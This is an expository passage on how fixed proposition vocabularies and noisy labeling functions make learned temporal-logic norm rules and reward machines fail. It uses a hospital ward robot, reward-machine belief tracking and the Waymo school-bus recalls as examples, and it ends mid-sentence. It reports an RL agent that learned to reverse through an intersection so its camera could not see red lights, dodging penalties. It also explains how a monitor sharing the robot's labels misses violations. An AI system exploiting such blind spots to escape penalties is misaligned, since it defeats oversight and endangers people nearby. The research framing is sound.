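# Grounding failures of fixed proposition vocabularies in learned norm rules

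## Norm rules, propositions and labeling functions

A norm rule is a formula that states what a social norm requires or forbids, such as "whenever a person is near, move slowly". It is written in temporal logic, a logic for statements about how things unfold over time. Engineers can write such a rule by hand, or a machine can learn one by observing people or other machines that follow the norm. The rule consists of propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a single moment ("a person is near"), joined by logical operators. The machine's designers choose the set of propositions, called the vocabulary, in advance. A sensor or a model then determines which propositions hold at each moment. A grounding failure is a mismatch between these results and the facts on which the norm depends, and it can make a machine behave badly even when it follows its rule exactly.

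Most earlier work on learning from demonstrations used inverse reinforcement learning instead, which looks for a reward function that scores each situation in a way that would explain the demonstrator's actions. In its standard form, this method has trouble with norms that depend on the past. *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) simulated a caregiving robot that had to give care exactly when the patient's last signal was consent. The patient signaled only occasionally, and the simulated state did not record the last signal. Across 500 trials, the robot that had learned a reward function chose the wrong action in 30% to 70% of the time steps. A temporal-logic formula can express this norm directly as "from consent until withdrawal".

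### Temporal logic on a five-step trace

The running example is a robot that carries medicine and linen around a hospital ward. Its designers gave it five propositions.

| Proposition | Holds when |
|---|---|
| near_person | a person is within two meters of the robot |
| in_conversation | people around the robot are talking with each other |
| interrupting | the robot speaks during such a conversation |
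| robot_speaks | the robot is speaking |
| slow | the robot moves at less than half a meter per second, or stands still |

Suppose the robot approaches a nurse and a patient who are talking, waits beside them, delivers a message once they have finished, and drives off. The resulting sequence of labels is a trace, which has five steps in this example.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
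|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| near_person | – | yes | yes | yes | – |
| in_conversation | yes | yes | yes | – | – |
| interrupting | – | – | – | – | – |
| robot_speaks | – | – | – | yes | – |
| slow | – | yes | yes | yes | – |

Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for checking computer programs, adds four main operators to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). G means "always", that is, now and at every later step. The formula G(near_person → slow) is true of the trace above, because a person is near at steps 2, 3 and 4 and the robot is slow at all three. The formula requires nothing at steps 1 and 5, when no person is near. If the robot had sped up at step 3 alone, the formula would be false.

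F means "eventually", that is, now or at some later step. F robot_speaks is true at step 1, since the robot speaks at step 4, and false at step 5. X means "next", so X slow is true at step 1 and false at step 4, when the robot is about to drive off.

U means "until". The formula (¬robot_speaks) U (¬in_conversation) requires the robot to stay silent until the conversation is over. The conversation is over at step 4 and the robot is silent at steps 1 to 3, so the formula is true. The robot may speak at step 4. If it had spoken at step 2, the formula would be false.

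Only two of the four operators, X and U, need their own definitions on finite traces. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026), X φ holds at step i if the trace has a step i + 1 and φ holds there. The formula φ U ψ holds at step i if ψ holds at some step j ≥ i of the trace and φ holds at every step from i up to but not including j. F φ is short for "true U φ", and G φ is short for ¬F ¬φ.

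These definitions have odd effects at the end of a recording. If the nurse and the patient go on talking past step 5, the until-formula is false even though the robot has kept silent throughout, because the second half never came true. The rule G(near_person → X slow) fails on every recording that stops while a person is near, whatever the robot did, because no step follows the last one. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes a strong "next", which is false at the last step, from a weak one, which is true there. Anyone who learns rules from short recordings has to choose between them.

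### The labeling function

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, describe a machine's surroundings as a Markov decision process. This is a set S of states, a set of actions, and a probability for each move from one state to another under each action. To this they add a finite set Π of propositions and a labeling function

L : S → 2^Π,

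where 2^Π stands for the collection of all subsets of Π. L(s) is thus the set of propositions that are true in state s. When the machine passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the labeling function turns them into the sequence L(s₀), L(s₁), L(s₂). A formula is true of the machine's path exactly when it is true of that sequence of labels.

Whether a path satisfies a formula therefore depends only on the path's labels. The definitions above reduce any formula to questions of the form "does this proposition belong to the label set at this step?", and the answers are the same for two paths whose labels agree at every step. Such paths satisfy exactly the same formulas. For the ward robot, five propositions allow at most 2⁵ = 32 different label sets. The hour, the identity of the person nearby and the state of the floor make no difference to any rule over this vocabulary, however long.

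In a simulation, the labeling function is a few lines of code with direct access to the state. On a real ward, the robot needs a detector, such as a camera with a recognition model, and detectors make errors. Most formula learners nevertheless assume the recorded traces are correct, as Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) note in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*.

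An advocate of reward functions could repair the caregiving robot by adding "last signal" to its state. Kasenberg and colleagues reply that designers rarely know beforehand which facts about the past a norm will depend on, and that knowing this comes close to knowing the norm already. The same objection applies to their own method, because choosing Π requires knowing beforehand which propositions a norm will depend on. They acknowledge this and grant that the assumption of ready-made propositions "may not be well-founded in reality". They respond that reward learners usually depend on hand-picked features as well, which is true but does not solve the problem.

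### How one learner finds a rule

In Kasenberg and Scheutz's early method, the learner, called the apprentice, starts from a few recorded paths of a demonstrator, a model of the environment, the propositions and the labeling function. It looks for a short formula that explains the recordings well.

Genetic programming generates the candidate rules. It evolves a population of 100 formula trees over 50 generations by recombining and mutating them and keeping the better ones. Every candidate has the form G φ, which means φ must hold at all times.

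To score a candidate, the learner needs a measure of how badly a path breaks it. A plain yes or no would be too coarse: given the rule "always p", it could not tell a path on which p fails once from a path on which p never holds. The learner therefore uses a violation cost, the discounted number of time steps that one must skip for the formula to hold:

Viol_φ(τ) = min Σ γᵗ, summed over the steps t in N,

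where the minimum runs over all sets N of steps whose removal from the path τ leaves a path that satisfies φ, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose the ward robot is slow at steps 2 and 4 but not at step 3, with a person near at all three. Removing step 3 makes G(near_person → slow) true. Time counts from zero, so the cost is γ², or 0.81 if γ is 0.9. The same lapse at the very first step would cost 1.

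A low violation cost proves little by itself, because a formula that nothing can violate has a cost of zero on every path. The learner therefore compares the demonstrator with a policy that picks its actions at random. With m demonstrations τ¹ to τᵐ, the score is

Obj(φ) = Σᵢ Viol_φ(τⁱ) − m · Viol_φ(random policy),

and lower is better. A good rule is one that the demonstrator mostly keeps and that random behavior mostly breaks. To compute the cost of a policy, Kasenberg and Scheutz translate the formula into an automaton, a finite machine that tracks how far the formula has progressed, and run it alongside the model of the environment. At each step the agent can let the automaton advance or suspend it, and every suspension costs 1 before discounting. Recordings are finite, so the learner assumes random behavior after the last recorded step. To assume continued obedience would make every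 candidate look better than the evidence allows.

This score is state-based, so it depends only on what happened. A second, action-based version depends on what the demonstrator could expect from its actions. The difference matters when an honest attempt usually fails, as in the paper's small SlimChance experiment.

Finally, the learner measures each formula's length as its number of symbols. It keeps length and score separate and retains every Pareto-efficient formula, meaning that no other candidate in the run is both shorter and better at explaining the recordings. The designers make the final choice.

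### CleaningWorld

Kasenberg and Scheutz tried the method on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot in a world with 77 states. Each state records how much dirt is left and how full the battery is. The robot can vacuum, dock, undock or wait, and there is also a dummy action for when its battery is flat. The vocabulary has roomClean, which is true when no dirt is left, batteryDead, which is true when the battery is empty, and one proposition for each action, which is true when the robot has just performed it. The designers supplied all of these propositions, and the learner could not add any.

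The demonstrator docks twice, both times with one unit of charge left. An observer would say that it recharges when the battery is low, but the vocabulary's only battery proposition is for a dead battery. A learned formula could at best describe the habit by when it occurs in the sequence of actions.

The demonstrator followed the rule G((X vacuum) U roomClean), which means that at all times it must keep vacuuming until the room is clean. The learner received three ten-step demonstrations, which were identical because the world is deterministic. The experimenters ran the search 20 times with each of the two scores.

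| Formula | Length | State-based score | Action-based score | Runs that returned it, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G roomClean | 2 | −208.70 | −72.74 | 20 |
| G(F roomClean) | 3 | −216.91 | −75.16 | 20 |
| G((X vacuum) U roomClean), the intended rule | 5 | −215.79 | −75.11 | 0 |

Every run returned the two simpler rules, and none recovered the intended one. The search did generate the intended formula, but G(F roomClean), "the room is always going to be clean at some point", is shorter and scores slightly better on both measures, so the intended rule dropped out. Kasenberg and Scheutz say that the simpler formulas, G roomClean in particular, arguably describe the behavior better because they lead to the same conduct with fewer symbols.

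That is a fair defense inside CleaningWorld, where vacuuming is the only way to get a clean room. In a world with a second way, such as a human with a broom, the rules would require different behavior. The evidence was also thin, because the room is never clean in the demonstrations. They begin with five units of dirt and end with one, so G roomClean is false at every recorded moment. It probably scores well because the demonstrator ends up close to a clean room with a full battery, whereas a random policy is likely to drain the battery first. The learner missed the rule even though all the labels were correct and the vocabulary was sufficient to state it, so a wrong rule does not prove a grounding failure.

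The method was also slow, averaging about nine hours per run for the action-based score, and is now mainly of historical interest. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (Neider and Gavran, 2018) replaced the random policy with negative examples. Its learner looks for the smallest formula that is true of all the good traces and false of all the bad ones. It uses a SAT solver to search for a formula of size 1, then size 2, and so on until one fits.

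By 2025, Bathie and colleagues' tool Bolt was learning formulas more than 100 times faster than earlier tools on 70% of its benchmark tasks. In 2026, Roy and Huang's learner, which queries a simulated teacher about whether particular traces are acceptable, identified all 36 of its target formulas using ten starting examples and, on average, fewer than seven queries.

Methods for learning norm rules still take the vocabulary as given. Roy and Huang fix a finite set of propositions before learning begins. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the propositions and the labeling function are known. Its learner recovered the rules for setting a dinner table with more than 90% similarity to the true ones. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (Roy, Pote and colleagues, 2025) learns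 formulas that include probabilities, such as "with a chance of at least 90%, deliver the coffee", and also takes the propositions and the labeling function as input.

Language models can try to infer a norm without writing a formula. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put them into simulated cafés and shops where a hidden, arbitrary norm applied, such as which door to leave by, and every violation was publicly marked. After 200 steps of watching and taking part, the best model finished its task without a violation in 55.3% of the test episodes. The models sometimes learned from sanctions against themselves but made little use of sanctions against others. They received everybody's position and every sanction in symbolic form, so poor perception probably explains little of the shortfall.

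### Reward machines

Some researchers encode tasks and rules in a reward machine, a finite-state machine that takes labels as input and outputs reward. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) define a simple reward machine as a finite set of states U, a starting state, a set of terminal states, and two functions of the current state and current label set, one that picks the next state and one that picks a reward. Their example is a robot that must bring coffee to an office without stepping on the decorations. The machine stays in its first state until it receives the label "coffee", then moves to a second state, where the label "office" ends the task with a reward of 1. In either state, the label for a broken decoration ends the task with no reward. The machine's state records what has happened so far, and two states would be enough to hold the last consent signal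 of the caregiving robot's patient. Like a formula, a reward machine depends on a labeling function. In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) point out that a user has to build that function by hand for each environment and task, and must either keep extending it or foresee every task at the start.

### Two rules for the ward

Suppose now that ward staff have steered the hospital robot by remote control for some weeks, and that a learner has drawn two rules from the recordings:

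R1 = G(near_person → slow)

R2 = G(¬interrupting)

R1 is conditional, with near_person as the trigger and slow as the requirement. R2 has no trigger and always forbids interrupting. The five-step trace above satisfies both. Each rule is sensible but can lead to bad conduct in any of four ways.

A miss occurs when the detector fails to report near_person, for example because a patient in a wheelchair is half hidden behind a curtain. The trigger of R1 then stays false, and the robot passes the patient at full speed even though, according to its labels, it has followed the rule. The opposite error is a false alarm, such as reporting near_person for a coat stand, which would make the robot slow down unnecessarily.

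A definition can be wrong even when every detector works. The designers defined interrupting as the robot speaking during a conversation. If the robot rolls silently between a doctor and a patient while one of them is talking, interrupting is false and R2 holds.

A fixed vocabulary can lack a proposition that a rule needs. At night, the staff drove the robot silently past sleeping patients. None of the five propositions refers to sleep, so no learner could have written down the rule to be silent near sleeping patients, however many nights of data it had.

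Situations can also arise that nobody foresaw. Suppose that months later the hospital installs screens through which doctors at home talk with patients in bed. Nobody has decided whether a doctor on a screen counts as a person nearby, or whether such a talk counts as in_conversation. The detector will output a value anyway, and whether the robot speaks over the doctor depends on that value.

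## Following a correct rule with wrong labels

Suppose R1, G(near_person → slow), is exactly the rule the ward staff follow, the designers defined both propositions well, and the robot obeys the rule at every step. The robot can still break the norm, because it applies the rule to labels that detectors sometimes get wrong.

### Four errors on one rule

R1 contains two propositions, and each can have a miss or a false alarm, which makes four possible errors. The label near_person comes from a camera with a recognition model, which can miss a patient behind a curtain or mistake a coat stand for a person. The label slow depends on the robot's speed, which the robot calculates by multiplying the wheels' rotation rate by their circumference. If a technician replaces the 20-centimeter wheels with 23-centimeter ones and forgets to change the setting, a robot moving at 0.55 meters per second registers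 0.48 and counts as slow. If the original wheels wear down to 18 centimeters, a true speed of 0.47 registers as 0.52 and counts as fast.

The hospital also runs a monitor, a program that checks the recorded trace against R1 and lists violations. Assume that the monitor uses the same labels as the robot.

| Error | Example | What the robot does | Norm kept in fact? | What the monitor reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
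| Miss on the trigger | A curtain half hides a patient | Passes the patient at full speed | No | No violation |
| False alarm on the trigger | A coat stand counts as a person | Slows down in an empty corridor | Yes | No violation |
| Miss on the requirement | Worn wheels make a slow robot register as fast | Brakes further, until the reading drops below the limit | Yes | A violation until then |
| False alarm on the requirement | Larger wheels make a fast robot register as slow | Passes the patient too fast | No | No violation |

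When the camera misses the patient or the larger wheels hide the robot's speed, the robot breaks the norm but the monitor records compliance. This can happen because near_person → slow is false only when near_person is true and slow is false. Wrongly deleting near_person from the labels or adding slow to them can therefore only hide a violation, while wrongly adding near_person or deleting slow can only make compliance look like a violation. For R2, G(¬interrupting), a missed interruption hides a violation and a false detection produces a false one.

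Designers can use this when they set up the detectors. Most recognition models output a score, and somebody has to choose the score above which an object counts as a person. A lower threshold for near_person means fewer misses and more false alarms, which under R1 delays the robot but protects the patients. The designers could also require a measured speed below 0.4 instead of 0.5 to allow for wheel errors. But the right direction depends on the rule. A third rule might let the robot speak only when somebody is there to listen, G(robot_speaks → near_person). Here near_person is the requirement, so a low threshold would hide violations. The robot could speak to a coat stand that the detector labels as a person, and no violation would be recorded. If this rule and R1 share one detector, no single threshold errs on the safe side for both.

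The monitor's log also misrepresents how well the robot behaves overall. Suppose the robot passes 1,000 people in a month, the camera misses 10 of them entirely, and the robot slows down for everyone the camera detects. The log then contains 990 encounters, all compliant, although the true compliance rate is 99%. If the camera had missed 300 people, the log would contain 700 encounters and still show 100% compliance, but the true rate would be 70%. The log measures whether the robot acts on its labels and contains no evidence about the misses. A more elaborate formula would not help, since the truth of any formula depends only on the labels. The hospital needs evidence that does not pass through the same detector, such as a second camera or a complaint from a nurse.

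### Base rates

A detector's sensitivity is the share of a proposition's occurrences that it reports, and its specificity is the share of the remaining moments at which it correctly reports nothing. Even when both are 99%, how far one can trust the detector's reports depends on how often the proposition holds.

Suppose the robot interrupts somebody in 1% of its time steps. Over 10,000 steps it interrupts in 100, and the detector reports 99 of those. It also raises a false alarm in 1% of the other 9,900 steps, which makes another 99 reports. Half of the 198 reports are false. Bayes' rule gives the same result for any numbers:

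P(p | alarm) = sensitivity · P(p) / [sensitivity · P(p) + (1 − specificity) · (1 − P(p))],

where P(p) is the prior, the probability that the proposition holds before anyone looks at the detector. Here it comes to 0.0099 / (0.0099 + 0.0099) = 0.5. With a prior of 10%, 92% of the alarms would be right, and with a prior of 0.1%, only 9%. To make nine in ten alarms right at a prior of 1%, the designers would need a specificity of about 99.9%, which means cutting the false alarms to a ninth.

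For R2, this means that half of the violations in the log never happened. The share of false reports grows as the robot improves, because real interruptions become rarer. The detector's reliability can also vary with the time of day. If someone is near the robot in 30% of its steps by day, about 98% of near_person alarms are correct, but in a corridor at night, where that share might be 1%, half of them are wrong.

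The detector is far more reliable when it gives no alarm. In the example, it is silent in 9,802 steps and wrong in one of them. That figure can also be misleading, because the detector misses one occurrence in a hundred, and the person the robot passes at full speed is one of those it misses.

Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, work through a similar case. Their agent moves on a 12 by 9 grid, where two cells hold a coffee machine and one is the office. It has a sensor for each, with a sensitivity and specificity of 99%. The prior for coffee is 2 in 108, so when the coffee sensor fires, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.65 that there is coffee. Without a signal, the probability would be 0.0002. By the same calculation, a signal from the office sensor would have a 0.48 probability of being correct, because there is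 only one office. Parac and colleagues attach these probabilities to the labels instead of a yes or no, and they also learn the reward machine itself from such traces.

The accuracy of the result depends on the prior. Parac and colleagues base theirs on how often each proposition occurs in the environment. Counting cells this way assumes that the agent is equally likely to be in any of them, but an agent on its way to fetch coffee is more likely to be in some cells than others. If it spent one step in ten at a coffee machine, the probability given the same alarm would be 0.92. They also assume that the probability of each proposition depends only on the current output of its own sensor, and they keep the sensor model fixed as new information comes in, so an agent that returns to a cell gets no benefit from remembering what was there.

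### Errors in rules with memory

R1 judges each step separately, so a wrong label at step 3 affects only the verdict on step 3. When a rule depends on earlier steps, a single wrong label can make later verdicts wrong too. For example, a two-state reward machine can store the last consent signal from the caregiving robot's patient. If the detector misses a withdrawal, the machine stays in the consent state until the next signal, which may not come for a long time. In the coffee task, a false "coffee" label moves the machine into its second state, and no transition moves it back. If the robot then goes to the office without coffee, the "office" label makes the machine give the full reward.

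Such errors build up over time. Suppose a machine can leave some state but never return to it, and the detector for the proposition that triggers the exit has a specificity of 99%, so it raises a false alarm in 1% of the steps where the proposition is false. If the false alarms are independent, the probability that the machine has wrongly left the state after k steps is 1 − 0.99ᵏ. That is 10% after ten steps, 63% after a hundred and 95% after three hundred, which takes five minutes at one label per second.

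Real detector errors are seldom independent. A camera that misses the patient behind the curtain at one step will probably miss them at the next, since the curtain has not moved. This makes the errors worse for R1. If the camera missed 1% of all steps at random, the robot would lose track of a patient for one step here and there, hardly long enough to speed up. If the same 1% is concentrated in a few encounters, the robot passes about one patient in a hundred at full speed for the whole encounter.

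Dependence also makes looking again less useful. A second look helps when the error comes from something that changes between looks, such as image noise. When the cause doesn't change, ten looks at the same coat stand from the same spot provide little more information than one. A program that counts them as ten independent pieces of evidence becomes overconfident in its conclusion.

### Three ways to track a rule's state

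Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, studied how this affects an agent that learns by trial and error. The agent knows the reward machine but cannot query the true labeling function, so it has to rely on an imperfect model of the propositions. It receives the true reward only during training. Because the right action depends on the machine's state, the agent must estimate that state, and the paper compares three ways to do so.

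The Naive method treats each prediction as a fact. If the model assigns a proposition a probability above 50%, the method counts it as true and the machine changes state accordingly. Any mistake carries over to every later estimate.

Independent Belief Updating (IBU) keeps a probability for every state of the machine. At each step it computes

bₜ(u) = Σ bₜ₋₁(u′) · Pₜ(σ),

where the sum runs over all earlier states u′ and label sets σ that would take the machine from u′ to u, and Pₜ(σ) is the probability that the model gives to σ at step t. This looks like the careful version of Naive, but it treats the labels at different steps as independent.

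Temporal Dependency Modelling (TDM) uses a model that takes the whole history and outputs a probability for each state of the machine, without tracking the state step by step. This lets the model learn which observations repeat each other.

The main example is a mining robot that has to dig up gold and carry it to a depot. It cannot reliably tell gold from worthless iron pyrite, and it has a fixed belief for each cell that the cell contains gold. For a cell with a belief of 0.3, IBU gives a probability of 0.3 that the robot has gold after one dig, 0.3 + 0.7 · 0.3 = 0.51 after two, and 1 − 0.7ᵏ after k, which passes 0.97 at the tenth dig. The right answer stays at 0.3 however often the robot digs, because the cell either contains gold or does not, so all the digs there succeed or all of them fail. IBU's answers would be correct if each dig were an independent draw with a 30% chance of gold.

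A better detector would not always correct IBU's errors. Li and colleagues call a tracking method consistent if, given an ideal model, it produces exactly the right probability for every possible history. All three methods are consistent when the agent can observe the full state of its environment, but only TDM is consistent when it cannot. The proof that IBU is inconsistent in that case uses a small example that amounts to a hidden coin. The coin shows heads or tails throughout, and the machine moves permanently into its second state as soon as "heads" holds. At each step the agent either learns which side is up or learns nothing, with equal chances. Suppose it learns nothing at the first step. The probability that the machine has moved is then 0.5. At the second step it learns that the coin shows tails. The coin must have shown tails all along, so the machine never moved and the right probability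 is now 0. But IBU's estimate stays at 0.5 or more whatever the model outputs, because IBU has already assigned 0.5 to the second state, the machine has no transition out of it, and the formula cannot use later evidence to lower an earlier estimate.

Li and colleagues then trained agents in four simulated environments. In the three below, the choice of tracking method changed what the agents did.

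| Method | Gold Mining | Traffic Light | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Digs at a nearby pyrite cell and heads for the depot | Reverses through the intersection, even on red | Enters the kitchen and does the chores |
| IBU | Digs again and again in the same places | Waits for green | Stays outside the kitchen |
| TDM | Digs at several different cells | Waits for green | Enters the kitchen and does the chores |

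In Traffic Light, the agent drives along a road to pick up a package and returns home. If it runs a red light on the way, it receives a penalty when it gets home. Its only camera points forward, so it cannot see the light when it crosses the intersection in reverse. Because the light is red less than half of the time, Naive predicts at each such crossing that no violation has occurred, and the agent learned to cross in reverse because that was faster. The agent was still penalized during training, but the penalties came late, and the estimated state had no record of the crossing that caused them. Li and colleagues attribute the behavior to Naive's inability to represent uncertainty. IBU and TDM can represent it, and with them the agent faced the light and waited.

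This is the missed trigger of R1, except that training also rewards missing it. If a ward robot drives under R1 and its training rewards speed but penalizes only the violations that appear in its labels, the training would similarly favor corridors where the robot's camera works badly.

In Kitchen, a cleaning agent must make sure the dishes, the stove and the trash are done before it leaves the house. Each chore has a one-third probability of being done already at the start, and the agent cannot check this from the foyer. IBU applies that one-third probability again at every step, so after t steps it estimates the probability that a given chore was done at some point as 1 − (2/3)ᵗ, which exceeds 98% after ten steps. The true probability that all three chores were done at the start is 1 in 27. The agent stayed outside the kitchen because its estimate of success rose as it wandered, while opening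 the door and doing chores carried a small penalty.

Naive did well in Kitchen because its mistake led the agent to check the chores. Each chore had a one-third probability of being done, which is below one half, so Naive predicted that none was done. This was often false, but it sent the agent into the kitchen, where it could see which chores were done. IBU did well in Traffic Light. Neither simple method fails everywhere, so success in one environment is weak evidence of success in another. In the fourth environment, where a robot car has to touch a pillar of a named color, agents with all three methods learned to succeed, although only TDM estimated the machine's state accurately on randomly generated paths. The detector's output was uncertain only at the edge of the range that counts as touching, so the agents drove closer. An agent that can act to resolve its own uncertainty may succeed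 with a crude estimate.

TDM performed well in all four environments, about as well as an agent with access to the true labels, but it needed a lot of labelled data. Outside the toy mining problem, Li and colleagues trained the models on 2,000 recorded episodes per environment, between 103,000 and 3.7 million time steps, each labelled with the true propositions and the true state of the machine. A simulator supplies these labels automatically, but on a ward somebody would have to watch the recordings and write them down. The model also works for only one machine, so changing the rule requires new training. Li and colleagues add that some transitions may occur too rarely for a model to learn them. In a norm rule, these rare transitions are likely to include the violations.

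Li and colleagues prove that the choice of model does not change which behavior is optimal, because the model's outputs are already a function of what the agent has observed. In principle, an agent with a good enough memory could learn the best behavior from the raw observations alone. In the experiments, however, agents that had a memory but did not use the machine's structure made little progress in any environment.

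They also tried GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as the detector in Traffic Light, asking it for the color of the cell under the agent without training it for the task. With Naive and IBU, it performed nearly as well as a model trained on true labels. This reduced the work of building a detector but didn't solve the problem of combining its outputs over time.

### What later work has added

Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026), in *RM-VLM*, build on this idea. A language model writes the reward machine and its propositions from a description of the task, and a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, labels the images. The tracker no longer takes the labels at face value. It uses each proposition's true positive rate (the sensitivity) and false positive rate (one minus the specificity), which Parac, Ardon and colleagues estimate by comparing the model's labels with true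 ones on some of the recorded paths. For a move from state u to state u′ when the detector reports the label set L̃, the tracker computes

C(u, u′, L̃) = Σ P(L | u) · P(L̃ | L),

where the sum runs over the true label sets L that would cause that move. P(L̃ | L) comes from the error rates, and P(L | u) is a prior that depends on the machine's current state. The tracker multiplies its old probabilities by these values and rescales them so that they add up to one.

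A language model writes the state-dependent prior from a description of the environment, and this prior can rule out impossible combinations, which IBU cannot do. If every object has both a color and a shape, for example, a report of a shape without a color must contain an error. The machine can also encode a required order. If an agent must unlock a drawer before opening it, a false alarm for "drawer open" cannot complete the task while the drawer is still locked. The rescaling also lets later evidence reduce the probability of a state that earlier evidence had favored, which the IBU formula does not allow. In grid navigation, robotic manipulation and object collection in a 3D world, agents trained with this method succeeded more often than agents trained with earlier rewards from vision-language models.

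The update still treats successive steps as independent, though. Take the coffee sensor on the 12-by-9 grid, with the same prior in both states of the machine. A first alarm gives a probability of 0.65 that the agent has found coffee. A second alarm on the same cell raises it to 0.88, and a third to 0.96. If the sensor's errors are independent from one reading to the next, two alarms on one cell justify more than 0.99. If something on that cell triggers a false alarm every time, they justify only 0.65. The formula gives 0.88 because it draws the true label afresh at every step, as though the coffee machine could appear or disappear between readings. Better error rates are unlikely to fix this. The update needs a model of what persists, which TDM learns from labeled histories and which a designer can write by hand for a small grid.

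### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

A case from a deployed system shows how hard it can be to tell from outside which label was wrong, or whether any label was. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, operates driverless taxis in several US cities. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that displays its stop signals and to remain stopped. This rule is like R1, with active bus signals as the trigger and standing still as the requirement. It is not publicly known whether Waymo writes its driving rules as temporal-logic formulas, and nothing in the official documents suggests that it learns them in that form. The traffic law serves here as a known rule that the cars should follow.

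In October 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after a Waymo car with no safety operator stopped for a school bus in Atlanta and then drove around it. The car passed the extended crossing arm on the bus's right side, close to children getting off, and then the extended stop arm on the left. The Austin school district documented 19 illegal passes. NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it had developed a software fix and would file a recall for it.

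The Atlanta car stopped at first and then drove on. Waymo gives a cause for such behavior in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed on December 10, 2025 for 3,067 vehicles. Waymo designs its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In some encounters, a car yielding to a school bus computed that it might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and it moved off to clear the way. The behavior appeared with a software release of August 20, 2025 that changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. Waymo does not mention any failure to detect the lights or the stop arm.

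On this account, the false alarm concerned a different proposition, roughly "this car is blocking a priority vehicle", which triggers a second rule requiring the car to move. When both rules are triggered, the car cannot satisfy both, and the software gave precedence to the wrong one. The fix changed the order so that clearing the way no longer outranks staying stopped for a bus with active signals. Waymo installed it on all affected cars between November 5 and November 17, 2025. At the time of the filing, the company knew of 12 citations related to the behavior and no collisions.

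A fix of this kind makes the false alarm harmless as long as the system labels the bus's signals correctly. On January 12, 2026, in Austin, a human supplied the wrong label. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents, describes the event in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out, on a dry road in clear daylight. An unoccupied Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to the company's remote assistance service. Another vehicle passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. In total, six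 vehicles passed the bus, and none hit anyone.

The agent wrongly answered that the rule's trigger was absent. Given that answer, the traffic rule did not require the car to wait, and a monitor that accepted the answer as the label would have recorded a lawful pass. Investigators had other evidence because the bus carried its own cameras, including some that record vehicles passing its stop arms. The preliminary NTSB report does not say why the agent answered "No" or what the car's own detectors had reported before it sent the question, and the agency has not yet determined the probable cause. The report supports the narrow conclusion that a remote human misjudged whether the signals were active and that the car then proceeded.

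The NTSB also began investigating a later incident, in Austin on March 25 (Audacy, *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*). On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which draws on the regulator's filing, reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified in its earlier investigation happened after November 17, 2025, the day Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. The query will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it has had no citations since March. In late November it also recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, partly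 because cars did not stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

The regulator's statement shows that the incidents continued after the fix, but not that the fix had no effect. Waymo dates the first known incident of the recalled behavior to September 22, 2025, eight weeks before it finished installing the fix, and the query came almost a year after installation ended. Comparing the periods before and after the fix would require the number of encounters with school buses in each, or at least the miles driven. The statement also doesn't give the number of later incidents that began with a wrong label. The January 12 report documents one, and NHTSA has left the causes of the others to the query.

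## Learning a rule from wrong labels

The ward robot's detectors also label the recordings from which a program learns its rules, so detector errors can change the learned rules. A learner's input can contain two kinds of error. A label error is a wrong proposition at some step of a trace, such as near_person when the robot passed a coat stand. A verdict error is a wrong judgment on a whole trace, such as when a nurse marks a recording of good conduct as unacceptable. Most learners that tolerate errors allow only for verdict errors.

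### The 10,000-step recording

Suppose the staff who steer the robot always follow R1, G(near_person → slow). In a recording of 10,000 steps, a person is near in 500, and the robot is slow in all 500. It is also slow in 10% of the other 9,500 steps because of doors and corners. The detector reports near_person in 95% of the steps where a person is near and in 2% of the rest.

| | Detector reports near_person | Detector reports nothing | Total |
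|---|---|---|---|
| Person near | 475 (all slow) | 25 (all slow) | 500 |
| Nobody near | 190 (19 slow, 171 fast) | 9,310 (931 slow, 8,379 fast) | 9,500 |
| Total | 665 | 9,335 | 10,000 |

The near_person label is true in 665 steps, and the robot is fast in 171 of them. A learner that treats the labels as correct finds a violation rate of 26% for a rule that the robot never broke. All 171 apparent violations come from false alarms, since a missed detection of R1's trigger can only hide a violation.

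The effect is larger for a learner that judges whole traces, since one apparent violation makes a G formula false on the whole trace. If we divide the recording into 100 traces of 100 steps, and each step independently has a 1.71% chance of an apparent violation, a trace has none with probability 0.9829¹⁰⁰, or about 18%. R1 is then false on about 82 of the 100 traces. Kasenberg and Scheutz's violation cost is less affected, because it counts the steps that one would have to skip to satisfy the rule.

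Designers who know the detector's error rates can correct the count. Let x be the number of steps in which a person was near and the robot was fast. The robot was fast in 8,550 steps altogether, so the expected number of near_person reports among them is

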